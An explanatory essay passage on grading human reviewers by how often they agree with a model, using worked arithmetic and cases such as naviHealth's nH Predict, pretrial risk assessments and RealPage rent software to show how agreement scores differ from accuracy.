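# Scoring human reviewers by their agreement with a model

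## What an agreement score is and who uses one

An agreement score measures how often a person's decisions match a model's output. Organisations use these scores where software recommends a decision and a person checks the recommendation before it takes effect, such as when an insurer decides how long to pay for a patient's care, a bail agency advises a judge, or a landlord sets a rent. The model can range from a one-page points scale to a system that has learned from millions of records. It takes in facts about a case and produces a recommendation, which the person may accept or change.

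The organisation then needs a way to tell whether that person does the job well. Counting matches is one of the easiest, because the software already stores both the recommendation and the final decision, so nobody has to open a file a second time.

In this invented example, a model at a city benefits office reads applications for housing support and recommends paying or refusing each one. A caseworker reads each file, sees the recommendation and decides. At the end of the month, her manager opens a report showing that she decided 200 applications and matched the model on 179 of them, or 89.5%. A colleague matched it on 97%. The manager asks her to explain the 21 cases where she disagreed with the model, but doesn't ask the colleague to explain any.

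He cannot tell from the report whether 89.5% is good or bad, because nobody has recorded which of the 200 applicants really qualified for support.

### Terms and symbols

The caseworker is the reviewer, the person who can accept or change a model's recommendation before it takes effect. Each of her 21 changes is an override. Assessing her work further requires knowing the right answers. Suppose an investigator checks all 200 files, establishes who qualified, and finds that the model was right on 180 and wrong on 20. The caseworker accepted 171 of the 180 correct recommendations and wrongly changed the other nine. She changed 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations and accepted the other eight. Five quantities describe the month's results.

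| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | Agreement rate | Share of cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the model's output | 179 of 200, or 89.5% |
| *R* | Reviewer accuracy | Share of cases in which the reviewer's decision is correct | 183 of 200, or 91.5% |
| *m* | Model accuracy | Share of cases in which the model's output is correct | 180 of 200, or 90% |
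| *a* | Correct acceptance rate | Share of the model's correct outputs that the reviewer accepts | 171 of 180, or 95% |
| *b* | Catch rate | Share of the model's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects | 12 of 20, or 60% |

The manager had only *A*. The other four depend on the investigator, whose findings serve as the reference standard. A reference standard is whatever an organisation treats as the right answer when it marks someone's decisions. Many people call it ground truth, which can make it sound more reliable than it is, since an organisation may pick a poor one. A manager who reads *A* as a grade is using the model's own output as the reference standard.

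The example has only two possible answers, so changing a wrong recommendation always produces the right one. Real cases often have more. If the answer is a number of days or a price, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, and such a case adds nothing to *A*, *R* or *b*.

Rubber-stamping means accepting the model's output without forming one's own judgement. A 97% agreement rate can come from a reviewer who does this, or from one who reads every file carefully and finds little to object to. To find out which, an office can use blind review, in which the reviewer decides before seeing the model's output, or add a seeded case, which has a known answer, to the reviewer's queue without telling them.

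Some offices check reviewers with a second-model audit, which scores their decisions by comparing them with the output of another model. These audits are vulnerable to shared errors, cases that two judges, human or machine, get wrong in the same way. Reviewers' decisions may also be used as training labels, the answers paired with past cases when a model learns from them.

### Four things that go by the name of agreement

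A claim that "our reviewers agree 95% of the time" is incomplete unless the writer specifies whom they agree with. There are four common possibilities, and an agreement rate measured for one cannot be used for another.

The benefits manager measured the caseworker's agreement with the model. The caseworker had the model's recommendation on her screen when she decided, so her judgement was not independent of it, and she may have matched it in some cases only because she saw it.

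An office can measure agreement between colleagues by having two reviewers decide the same files separately. Researchers call this agreement inter-rater reliability. A low score means that an applicant's result depends on which reviewer gets the file. The comparison treats both reviewers equally, so a disagreement does not by definition make either one wrong. A high score does not prove that either is right, because people who learned the job in the same office may apply the same mistaken rule.

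An auditor usually re-decides a sample of finished cases, with more time or more authority than the reviewer had. The organisation's rules make the auditor's answer the reference standard, but its reliability depends on how the auditor reached it. It is more informative if the auditor telephoned the applicant and obtained new documents. An auditor who reads the same file, with the same recommendation at the top, may just be repeating the model's judgement.

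Agreement with the truth is accuracy, *R*. Measuring it requires facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion of the file, such as whether the defendant came to court or whether the tumour was there. People often learn these facts late, and sometimes never, which explains much of the appeal of the other three.

Documents from litigation, journalism and government describe three working scorecards that measure reviewers' agreement with a model. The scorecards differ in what they count and in the consequences of a low score, and the quality of the evidence for them varies widely.

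### naviHealth and the projected length of stay

Medicare Advantage plans are private, taxpayer-funded alternatives to Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. When a member leaves hospital after a stroke or a broken hip, the plan decides whether to pay for a stay in a nursing home and when to stop. naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, uses a tool called nH Predict to help manage these decisions. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth, the Estate of Gene B. Lokken and seven other plaintiffs say the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients to project a length of stay and a discharge date.

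STAT, a health news site, revealed the scorecard. According to STAT's summary of its series, on the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* page, the company's overall target was to keep stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and employees had to follow the projections almost exactly or risk being fired. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, dates the target to 2023 and attributes it to naviHealth's internal documents.

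One per cent is a very narrow margin for a nursing-home stay. Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters behind the series, describe a patient named Walter, whose stay the algorithm had projected at 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's coverage criteria, two days before the company issued its payment denial. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, which had hired naviHealth, declined to discuss her case, citing privacy law. The case came to STAT's notice for reasons other than the target, but it illustrates how small the margin is. One per cent of 16.6 days is about four hours, and even the nearest whole number, 17 days, misses the projection by 2.4%.

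Patients stay for roughly whole days, so a target of 1% hardly makes sense for a single patient. It makes more sense as an average over many patients, and STAT's word "overall" suggests that reading. The difference affects how much room the staff had. If two patients are each projected to stay 20 days, and one stays 25 and the other 15, the total is exactly on target, although the reviewer departed from the model by a quarter in both cases. A target on the total allows departures in one direction as long as others offset them, but it doesn't allow a reviewer to conclude that the model's projections are too short in general.

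This scorecard measures the staff who manage the stays against the model's projection, which serves as the reference standard. The plaintiffs say that naviHealth disciplines and fires employees who deviate from the projection, whether or not the patient needs the additional care.

That is an allegation, and it has fewer independent sources than the number of places repeating it might suggest. The plaintiffs' footnotes for both the target and the discipline lead back to a STAT article of November 2023. When the plaintiffs repeat the charge about discipline, they make it "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but don't yet claim to know it first-hand. The newspaper series, the lawsuit and the later commentary therefore all rely on what STAT's reporters saw in internal documents and heard from employees. That evidence may well be good, but no court has yet ruled on whether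 the allegation is true.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that contains naviHealth, said claims that naviHealth is used for adverse coverage decisions "are false". The spokesperson said that qualified physicians determine medical necessity and that nH Predict is a care-support tool that helps families and providers plan a recovery. KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* reports that, according to former and current insiders, staff treated nH Predict's projection as a first guess before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and the new owners made it closer to an instruction.

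The spokesperson's statement and the reported target can both be true, because a physician may sign every determination while her employer measures how far her patients' stays differ from the projections. Optum's denial concerns who decides coverage and doesn't address whether those people had a target to meet.

Evidence on that point may exist in UnitedHealth's files, and the plaintiffs, who sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, have been trying to obtain it. A magistrate judge ruled on their document requests on March 9, 2026. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the judge granted at least part of six of the seven categories of request and ordered UnitedHealth to hand over performance evaluations and compensation records for care coordinators and medical directors, but refused a demand for all employee disciplinary records. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into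 Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) counts two categories granted in full, three in part and two denied, and lists employee incentives for using nH Predict among the denials. The two accounts also disagree about records of the naviHealth acquisition. They may be sorting a mixed ruling in different ways, but the difference bears directly on the scorecard, because performance evaluations would show whether managers rated individual staff on their distance from the projection, and incentive records would show whether anyone's pay depended on it.

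The judge also allowed the plaintiffs to obtain documents going back to January 2017, although UnitedHealth had argued that nothing before July 2019, when it deployed nH Predict, was relevant. The older records could be useful because they cover a period when staff made decisions about post-acute care without seeing the tool's projection.

The suit continues. naviHealth also served Humana, and HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Humana now faces a class action on nearly identical facts. In a separate case, plaintiffs say Cigna's doctors used a system named PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is right, the doctors were plainly rubber-stamping, and the time they spent per claim would be enough to detect it without an agreement score.

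### Recommendation and concurrence rates in pretrial services

A government body recommends, in print, the scorecard that American pretrial agencies use. When the police arrest someone, a judge must decide whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. In many places a pretrial services officer first interviews the defendant and fills in a risk assessment, usually a points scale that estimates the chance of a missed court date or a new arrest. The officer then recommends release, release under supervision, or detention, and the judge decides. Both the officer and the judge can depart from what the risk assessment implies, and the field has a measure for each of them.

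The National Institute of Corrections, a federal agency that advises prisons, jails and pretrial services, first published its set of measures as *Measuring What Matters* (2011). The recommendation rate concerns the officers:

*recommendation rate = recommendations that follow the risk assessment ÷ all recommendations*

The concurrence rate concerns what happens to defendants once the court has ruled:

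*concurrence rate = defendants whose detention status or supervision level corresponds to their assessed risk ÷ all assessed defendants*

Both are agreement rates in the sense of *A*, with the risk assessment as the model. Neither fraction includes what the defendant did afterwards. If a judge releases a man whom the tool rates as high-risk, the decision lowers the concurrence rate, even if the man later attends every hearing and stays out of trouble.

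The institute suggests that officers override the tool in 5 to 15% of cases, which means following its recommendation in 85 to 95%, and it wants a supervisor to sign off on overrides. An agency whose officers almost never override the tool is therefore outside the suggested range. By contrast, an insurer's target of staying as close as possible to a projection sets no minimum for departures. The sign-off still encourages agreement, because officers have to persuade a supervisor only when they disagree with the tool.

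Beside these rates stand measures of what became of the defendants. Virginia's version shows how the two kinds fit together. Kunkel and White (2014), in *Measuring for Results in Pretrial Services*, set out eight measures for a state where 31 local agencies then served 97 of 133 cities and counties. Three are outcome measures, and each is a plain percentage of defendants under supervision:

- The court appearance rate counts those who attend all their court dates.
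- The public safety rate counts those whom nobody charges with a new offence during supervision. A new charge counts only if the alleged offence took place in that period, and arrests for probation or parole violations do not count.
- The success rate counts those who pass both of these tests and also keep their release, with no revocation for a technical violation such as a missed appointment.

The other five are process measures, and three of them are agreement rates: a recommendation rate, a concurrence rate between the court's release decision and the assessment, and a concurrence rate for the level of supervision. Two of these apply only at sites that use the Praxis, a grid that turns a risk score and a charge into a recommendation. Kunkel and White explain that outcome measures show whether an agency achieves its mission, while process measures track the key steps toward it, including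 whether staff and courts base their decisions on risk.

That division was new. In 2011 the institute had listed the concurrence rate as an outcome measure alongside appearance, safety and success, as though a judge's agreement with the tool were a goal of the pretrial system. Virginia reclassified it as a process measure three years later. The institute did the same in its second edition, for which it commissioned a network of pretrial executives to review the measures and survey agency directors. Outcomes in that edition relate to three principles of bail: maximising release, court appearance and public safety. Agreement with the tool is still listed, but as a performance measure that an agency may want to track for other reasons.

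The consequences fall mostly on agencies. Virginia reports its measures quarterly, with the stated purpose of helping directors spot good practice, take corrective action and show funders what their money buys. The score affects an individual officer through the supervisor's signature. The concurrence rate also counts judges' decisions, but judges do not work for the agency that computes it and can ignore it.

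These measures are a matter of public record, unlike naviHealth's target. It is harder to establish from guidance documents how widely agencies compute them or what directors do to an officer with a low rate. Virginia developed its set for statewide use. Indiana's courts publish their own list, *Pretrial Outcome Performance Measures*, which gives a formula for each measure and links to the institute's publication.

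### RealPage and the accepted rent

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to apartment managers. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued it under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, alleging that it helped competing landlords align their prices. Most of the case concerns the pooling of landlords' confidential data, but one part describes in unusual detail how RealPage measures its users' agreement with its model and tries to raise it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) reprints the amended complaint and the settlement terms. The account below is the Department's version of events.

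Every morning a property manager receives a model's recommended price for each floor plan in the building. She can accept it, keep yesterday's rent, or enter her own price. She can accept many recommendations at once but cannot reject them in bulk. For each one she declines, she must write a business justification based on something the model could not have taken into account, such as building work on the site. Her review is due by 9:30. A RealPage pricing adviser then reads her justifications, accepts the prices they agree on within the hour, and takes any dispute to her regional manager, who is usually her boss. The adviser also goes to the regional manager if she wants to lower a rent that the model would raise.

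A landlord can also turn on the software's auto-accept function, which approves recommendations without the manager if they fall within set limits, by default a change of 3% in a day and 8% in a week. RealPage trained its advisers to get clients to widen those limits over time, and to hold an "accountability conversation" with clients who resisted. If a client would not use auto-accept, the advisers were to suggest turning it on with limits of zero, so that later conversations could be about the size of the limits.

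RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final price came within 1% of it. By that definition, landlords across the country accepted 40 to 50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. The Department argues that this understates the software's influence, noting that nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation and more than 85% were within 5%. A RealPage employee had similarly said within the company that the distance between the two prices was a better gauge of adoption than a count of acceptances and rejections.

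The same managers setting the same rents have an agreement rate of under 50% or over 85%, depending on the width of the band. If the recommended rent is $2,000, a manager who charges $1,970 has rejected the recommendation under a 1% band and accepted it under a 2.5% band. A manager who charges $1,900 has accepted it only under the widest band, though her tenant pays $1,200 a year less than the recommended rent. Any agreement rate for a numerical output needs a tolerance, and somebody has to choose it. RealPage's customers look independent under the tolerance it chose and compliant under the Department's.

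The wider band also has a weakness that the Department does not address when it cites the 85%. Rents usually change little from day to day, so a manager can ignore the recommendation and still land close to it. If yesterday's rent was $1,960 and today's recommendation is $2,000, a manager who leaves the price alone is within 2% of the model. Measuring the model's influence would require knowing how close the final prices would have been if nobody had seen a recommendation. The friction the Department describes, including written reasons and calls to the boss, is better evidence of pressure than the percentages are.

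The model also has no obvious replacement as the reference standard. Nobody observes the rent that would have earned the landlord the most, let alone the rent that a competitive market would have produced, and the two may differ. Clients of the advisory service agreed to judge the software by revenue growth, not occupancy. Even a manager who was right to cut a rent to fill an empty flat would therefore have had trouble showing it.

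RealPage checks the property manager's decisions against the model's price. According to the Department, a manager who overrides that price faces extra work and the attention of her superior. This sanction is milder than the dismissals that naviHealth's critics allege, but it comes on the same morning as the override.

RealPage has not stood trial on any of this. The Department filed a proposed settlement in November 2025, and Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported the judge's approval in May 2026. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). North Carolina's own case continues, and a group of states has urged the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal ends their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Renters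 brought separate class actions against dozens of landlords, and Monterose (2026) covers those settlements in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*.

Under the federal settlement, RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede a user's rejection of a recommended price. It may not reward users for accepting prices, or its own employees for getting users to accept them. It may keep auto-accept if each landlord sets its own limits. A court-appointed monitor oversees compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts for seven unless the court extends it or the government ends it early. Landlords may still use the software to record their managers' decisions to reject or override a price, so an employer can still count its managers' overrides.

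## Agreement compared with accuracy

A reviewer's agreement rate and her accuracy differ only because of the cases the model gets wrong. When the model is right, accepting its recommendation raises both figures and changing it lowers both. When the model is wrong, accepting raises agreement and lowers accuracy, while overriding does the reverse. The 200 files of the invented benefits caseworker fall into four groups:

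| Model | Reviewer | Share of all cases | Caseworker's files | Adds to *A*? | Adds to *R*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | *m·a* | 171 | Yes | Yes |
| Right | Overrides | *m*(1 − *a*) | 9 | No | No |
| Wrong | Accepts | (1 − *m*)(1 − *b*) | 8 | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Overrides | (1 − *m*)*b* | 12 | No | Yes |

Adding up the groups that count towards each measure gives two formulas:

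*A = m·a + (1 − m)(1 − b)*

*R = m·a + (1 − m)·b*

Both contain the correct outputs that the reviewer accepts, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the model's errors:

*A − R = (1 − m)(1 − 2b)*

For the caseworker, that is 0.1 × (1 − 1.2), or −2 percentage points, the difference between her agreement of 89.5% and her accuracy of 91.5%.

If she had caught 13 of the model's errors instead of 12, she would have made 184 correct decisions instead of 183, but matched the model 178 times instead of 179. Each extra error she catches raises her accuracy by half a percentage point and lowers her agreement score by the same amount.

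Agreement with the model overstates reviewers' accuracy if they miss more than half of the model's errors and understates it if they catch more than half. When two reviewers catch the same share of errors, agreement ranks them correctly by accuracy, because they differ only in how many good recommendations they wrongly reject. When they accept the same share of good recommendations but catch different shares of errors, it ranks them in reverse order of accuracy.

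The formulas hold only for yes-or-no decisions.

### Equal scores and unequal reviewers

Three more invented reviewers work with the same model, which is right 90% of the time:

| Reviewer | *a* | *b* | *A* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamper | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Harmful reviewer | 8/9 | 0% | 90% | 80% |

The rubber-stamper gets the highest possible score and leaves every model error in place. The perfect reviewer scores ten points lower, the same as the harmful reviewer, so a manager who looked only at *A* could not tell those two apart. Over 200 files, both override the model 20 times. The perfect reviewer corrects all 20 of the model's errors, while the harmful reviewer changes 20 correct recommendations into wrong ones and misses every error.

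An override of a yes-or-no recommendation is always either a repair or a mistake. The agreement rate gives the total of the two, and what the reviewer adds to the model depends on the difference:

*1 − A = repairs + mistakes*

*R − m = repairs − mistakes*

Repairs and mistakes are shares of all cases. If the manager knows *m*, he can work out how far *R* could be from it. The caseworker's colleague matched the model on 97% of her files, so she overrode it six times in 200. If the model was right on 90% of her files, her accuracy is between 87% and 93%, depending on how many of the six overrides were repairs. She caught at most six of the model's 20 errors and let at least 14 through. The caseworker, whom the manager asked to explain herself, let eight through.

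Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues do the same calculation in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) for a model that is right two-thirds of the time. If people follow it in two-thirds of cases, their accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%. The range narrows as agreement rises, and at full agreement their accuracy equals the model's. The paper's range for 90% agreement, 43.3% to 77.7%, looks like a mistake. People who change a tenth of the decisions can move accuracy by at most ten percentage points either way, so the range should run from 56.7% to 76.7%.

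The same paper reports a pilot experiment in which agreement and accuracy seem to have diverged. The researchers recruited 121 people online and asked each to decide on 12 loan applications while seeing a model's recommendations, eight of which were right. Some participants also saw the financial return the model predicted for each option. They tended to follow the recommendations more often than the others did, especially when the model was wrong. The findings are preliminary, but a manager who scored these participants on agreement would have concluded that the extra information improved their decisions.

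In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023), a later paper by mostly the same team, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues complain that researchers often conflate how much people rely on a model with how well they decide.

Medical regulators have faced the same problem with diagnostic tests. A company that wants to sell a new test may have no definitive way to find out who has the disease, so it compares the new test with an older one. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that agreement with the older test does not measure correctness. In its worked example, 220 people take both tests, and the results match for 211 of them (95.9%). Both tests are wrong for seven of those 211 people. The new test is right for eight of the nine people whose results differ.

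The formulas fit when the older test takes the model's place and the new test takes the reviewer's. The older test is right on 205 people and wrong on 15, and the new test avoids eight of those 15 errors. That catch rate is just over half, so the new test's agreement with the older one should be slightly below its accuracy. The new test matches the older one on 211 people and is correct on 212.

The FDA guidance also explains why further statistical analysis of the matches alone cannot show which test is better. A new test that is better than the old one will agree with it poorly, and so will a new test that is worse than a good old one.

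Agreement also depends on the mix of cases. In the FDA's example, quadrupling the number of healthy people without changing either test raises agreement from 95.9% to 97.5%. In an office, the difficulty of the queue also affects agreement. If the manager moved the caseworker to complicated applications on which the model is right only 70% of the time, and she still accepted 95% of good recommendations and caught 60% of bad ones, her agreement would fall from 89.5% to 78.5%. Her accuracy would also fall, from 91.5% to 84.5%, but it would exceed the model's by 14.5 percentage points instead of 1.5.

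### Cohen's kappa

Statisticians have a standard refinement of raw agreement. Two people who each approve 95% of applications will agree on most of them even if neither reads a word, so a high percentage can mean very little. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

*κ = (A − Aₑ) ÷ (1 − Aₑ)*

*Aₑ* is the agreement expected if the reviewer and the model each kept their own overall rates of approving and refusing but decided independently. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as expected by chance.

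Kappa does detect one kind of inattentive reviewer, the kind who approves every payment without looking. If the model recommends payment in 95% of cases, this reviewer agrees with it 95% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is also 95%, so kappa is 0.

Kappa does not lower the rubber-stamper's score. Her observed agreement is 1, so the formula becomes (1 − *Aₑ*) ÷ (1 − *Aₑ*), which equals 1 unless the model gives every case the same answer, when kappa is undefined. Kappa also fails to distinguish the perfect reviewer from the harmful one. Suppose the model recommends paying half of the 200 applicants, and its errors and the harmful reviewer's mistakes are spread evenly between payments and refusals. Both reviewers then have an observed agreement of 90% and an expected agreement of 50%, so both get a kappa of (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.8.

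Kappa fails here because it is calculated only from the reviewer's decisions and the model's outputs, not from the correct answers. The FDA makes the same point about every agreement measure it discusses, including kappa. It recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative results. This would show a manager whether a reviewer mostly overrides refusals or payments, but a reviewer who always agrees with the model would still score 100% on both measures.

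Researchers who study how people use advice from AI have mostly turned to measures that take the right answers into account. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Eight reported an agreement rate, thirteen reported how often people accepted wrong advice (1 − *b*), and eight reported how often they rejected correct advice (1 − *a*). The review probably overstates how widely the field uses the last two measures, because it left out studies that measured only agreement, accuracy or changes of mind.

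Even *a* and *b* don't show whether the advice changed a person's answer, since she may accept a correct recommendation because she had already reached the same answer. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants therefore decided once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures that use both decisions. The first is how often people switched to the model's answer when they had started wrong and the model was right. The second is how often they kept their own answer when they had started right and the model was wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise counts acceptance only where the person and the model at first disagreed, and reports it separately for correct and incorrect advice. Someone must establish which answers were right before any of these measures can be calculated.

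### The charge of circularity

The arithmetic supports a more general complaint, that scoring reviewers by agreement assumes the answer to the question the organisation should be asking. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. An organisation has a reviewer, instead of letting the model decide alone, so that somebody catches the model's errors.
2. Under an agreement score, a decision counts as correct if it matches the model's output and as incorrect if it does not.
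3. When the model is wrong, the correct decision never matches its output.
4. So whenever the model is wrong, a reviewer who decides correctly loses a mark, and one who repeats the error gains one.
5. These are the cases that justify having a reviewer, so the score has the wrong sign on exactly those cases.

The second step is the definition of the score. The third is true by the meaning of "wrong", even when there are many possible answers. A reviewer who leaves a wrong rent unchanged is certain to be wrong, although she might also be wrong if she changed it.

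The objection to agreement scores is that they are circular. A manager who wants to know whether review improves on the model has to allow for cases where the reviewer is right and the model is wrong, but an agreement score can't identify them because it treats the model's answer as correct. A reviewer who changes nothing gets the highest score, so no score could show that the review was worth paying for.

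A critic of this argument has two options left. They can accept the conclusion but deny that it matters much, either because the model is so rarely wrong or because every other standard has faults too. Or they can reject the opening premise and say that reviewers serve some other purpose.

### When the model is almost always right

The gap between *A* and *R* is at most the model's error rate. If the model is right 99% of the time, agreement is within one percentage point of accuracy, which a defender of this scoring method can reasonably call close enough.

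The defender can also point out that overriding a model is riskier when the model is better. Suppose the caseworker still accepts 95% of correct recommendations and catches 60% of wrong ones, but now reviews 10,000 recommendations from a model that is right on 9,900. She corrects 60 of its 100 errors and overturns 495 of its correct answers. Her accuracy is about 94.7%, well below the 99% the office would get by accepting every recommendation. Her agreement rate of about 94.5% would count against her, and in this case that is the right result.

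A more selective reviewer might override the model in 100 of the same 10,000 cases, correcting 80 errors and introducing 20. She reduces the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 40, but her agreement rate is 99%, so she ranks below a rubber-stamper who corrects nothing. One percentage point is a small error in a measure of accuracy, but it is also the most that any reviewer could add to this model's accuracy. The agreement rate is therefore least informative about how much she improves on the model's decisions, which is what the office wants from her.

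These two reviewers differ in how many of their overrides are right. For yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer improves on the model if more than half of her overrides are right, however accurate the model is. People who overrule a good model often fall short of that, which is the best argument for discouraging overrides. But the agreement rate does not show which reviewers fall short, so someone has to check the overrides themselves.

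If *A* is below 2*m* − 1, the reviewer must be less accurate than the model, because she has made more than twice as many overrides as the model made errors. For a model that is 90% accurate, this threshold is 80%. Above the threshold, a manager who knows only *A* and *m* cannot tell whether she is helping or doing harm, unless she never overrides the model.

### Imperfect standards and circular ones

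A defender may also argue that some flaws in the reference standard are unavoidable, because auditors make mistakes and facts come in late. Medicine accepts this as normal. According to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of how researchers evaluate tests when they have no perfect standard, accuracy studies compare a new test with the best one currently available. By the same reasoning, the defender may say, the office could use the model as its standard if the model is the best judge it has.

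A standard can be quite inaccurate and still rank reviewers correctly. Suppose a model is right on 90% of files, and an auditor who re-decides them without seeing its recommendations is right on only 80%, with errors independent of the model's. Measured against the auditor over a large number of files, a perfect reviewer scores 80%. A rubber-stamper, who always accepts the model's recommendation, scores 74%, because she matches the auditor on the 72% of files where he and the model are both right and the 2% where both are wrong. These scores are too low and too close together, but they put the better reviewer first. Measured against the model, which is more accurate than the auditor, the perfect reviewer scores 90% and the rubber-stamper 100%.

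The auditor's overall accuracy matters less than how often he is right on the files where the model is wrong. Catching a model error tends to raise a reviewer's score if the auditor is right on more than half of those files, and to lower it if he is right on fewer than half. This auditor is right on 80% of them. If the model is used as the standard instead, the figure is zero by definition, and making the model more accurate does not change that.

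Real audits can fall anywhere between the two. If the auditor reads the recommendation first and simply adopts it on 60% of files, he can be right on no more than 40% of the model's errors. Reviewers scored against him would still lose marks for catching mistakes he missed, even though he is a separate person with his own login.

Researchers in diagnostic medicine call this kind of contamination incorporation bias. It arises when the result of the test being evaluated forms part of the reference standard. *Incorporation bias*, a post on the emergency-medicine blog First10EM, gives the example of troponin, a protein that doctors measure in the blood when they suspect a heart attack. If the doctors who made the final diagnoses in a study relied partly on troponin, the troponin test will look more accurate at detecting heart attacks than it is.

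*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) lists incorporation bias and imperfect gold standard bias as separate categories. The FDA also distinguishes error in the standard from incorporation of the test's result into it. Either problem can occur without the other. A panel of doctors may misdiagnose a patient without having seen the new test's result, or may see the result and still reach the right diagnosis.

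Hiding a test's results from the experts who judge its accuracy keeps the results from influencing them, but it can also lead them to wrong conclusions. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)* compared two kinds of scan for a bowel disease that no single test can confirm, so it used a panel of experts as the standard. The scans might look too accurate if the panel saw them, but without them the panel might misdiagnose the patients. The protocol mentions a compromise, in which the panel forms an opinion without the scans and then revises it after seeing them, but rejects this as impractical for a trial of that size. An office that checks its reviewers faces a similar choice, because an auditor who never sees the model's output may miss something the model detected.

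The parallel with an agreement score is close but not exact. In the troponin study, the result under evaluation influences the standard. An agreement score evaluates the reviewer against the model's output, which she did not produce. It first inflates the accuracy of the model, which scores 100% against itself, and then inflates the reviewer's accuracy to the extent that she copies the model's errors. The parallel becomes exact for a reviewer who rubber-stamps the model's output, because her decision is the same as the standard. The closest parallel to the medical case may come from policing. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* criticises three studies of how police evaluate whether someone is under the influence of drugs. In all three, the same field sobriety test served as both the test under evaluation and the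 standard for impairment.

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) adds a third problem, easily confused with incorporation. Of 44 studies of AI systems that look for infection around the roots of teeth, 34 compared the system with a person's reading of the same image or with a standard that could not be identified from the paper. Both the system and the person reading the same image would miss a lesion that the image did not show. This was not incorporation, because the system's output did not enter the person's reading. Such shared errors matter most when one model audits another, but a human auditor who has only the same thin file may also make them, even if he does not see the recommendation.

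### Soboroff's ceiling

Researchers who build search engines have had a parallel dispute about using models as judges. To compare search engines, they need an answer key that records which documents are relevant to each query. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology produces these keys for an annual evaluation called TREC, and six contractors typically take two to four weeks to read the documents for one set of tasks. Large language models could read them much faster. Soboroff, a researcher at the institute writing in a personal capacity, argues against using them in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024).

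He observes that judging relevance and searching are the same task, since a search engine and whoever writes the answer key both predict which documents are relevant. The evaluation scores the engine's predictions as if the key's were the truth, so "no system can outperform the evaluation's answer key". A search engine gets full marks if it ranks every document in the key above every document outside it. If a better engine finds a relevant document that the judge overlooked, it loses marks because the key counts that document as irrelevant. Any engine that improves on the judge has to disagree with the judge somewhere, and each disagreement counts as an error.

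Soboroff states this as a theorem, but it is close to true by definition. It matters when a language model writes the answer key, because then nothing can be shown to be better than that model, and next year's better model will look worse than this year's.

He had seen something similar in a 2001 experiment, in which he and two colleagues replaced the human key with documents chosen at random from those the competing engines had retrieved. Under the random key, the best engines looked like the worst. Two other researchers later explained that many engines tend to retrieve the same relevant documents, so the random key rewarded popular choices. The best and worst engines both scored badly because they found documents that no other engine had found. In the same way, the perfect and harmful reviewers both score 90%.

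Soboroff also remarks that one could treat the search engine's output as the truth and measure the human judge against it. He means this to show how arbitrary the choice of truth is, but organisations that score reviewers by their agreement with a model do this in practice.

He accepts that human keys also impose a ceiling, since a search engine that surpassed the human judge would lose marks for it. But he argues that people chose human judgement as the ideal because search engines exist to serve human needs, and that they have no such reason to choose a particular model. He makes an exception for a judge that has information the competing engines lack. For example, a model that has learned from human relevance judgements on the same queries can fairly mark engines that have not. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), which had raised the worry about circularity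 a year earlier, also allows for this exception and adds that the judge might be a model too expensive to run as a search engine.

Human reviewers often have information the model lacks. A caseworker can telephone the applicant, and a property manager can see the scaffolding outside the building. RealPage implicitly acknowledged this when it asked managers to justify their overrides with facts the model could not have taken into account. One exception is a fraud model that uses payment records its reviewers are not allowed to open. Its disagreement with a reviewer is evidence against her judgment, though the score would still need some way to credit her when the model is wrong.

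### When the job is to apply a rule

The remaining objection is that reviewers are not there to catch errors. Some jobs consist of applying a rule consistently, and the software may simply implement that rule. If the law gives a certain payment to households below a certain income, a caseworker who thinks the threshold is unfair should still apply it. A correct decision is then one that follows the rule. If the software applies the rule perfectly, *m* is 1, the terms for model errors vanish from both formulas, and *A* equals *R*.

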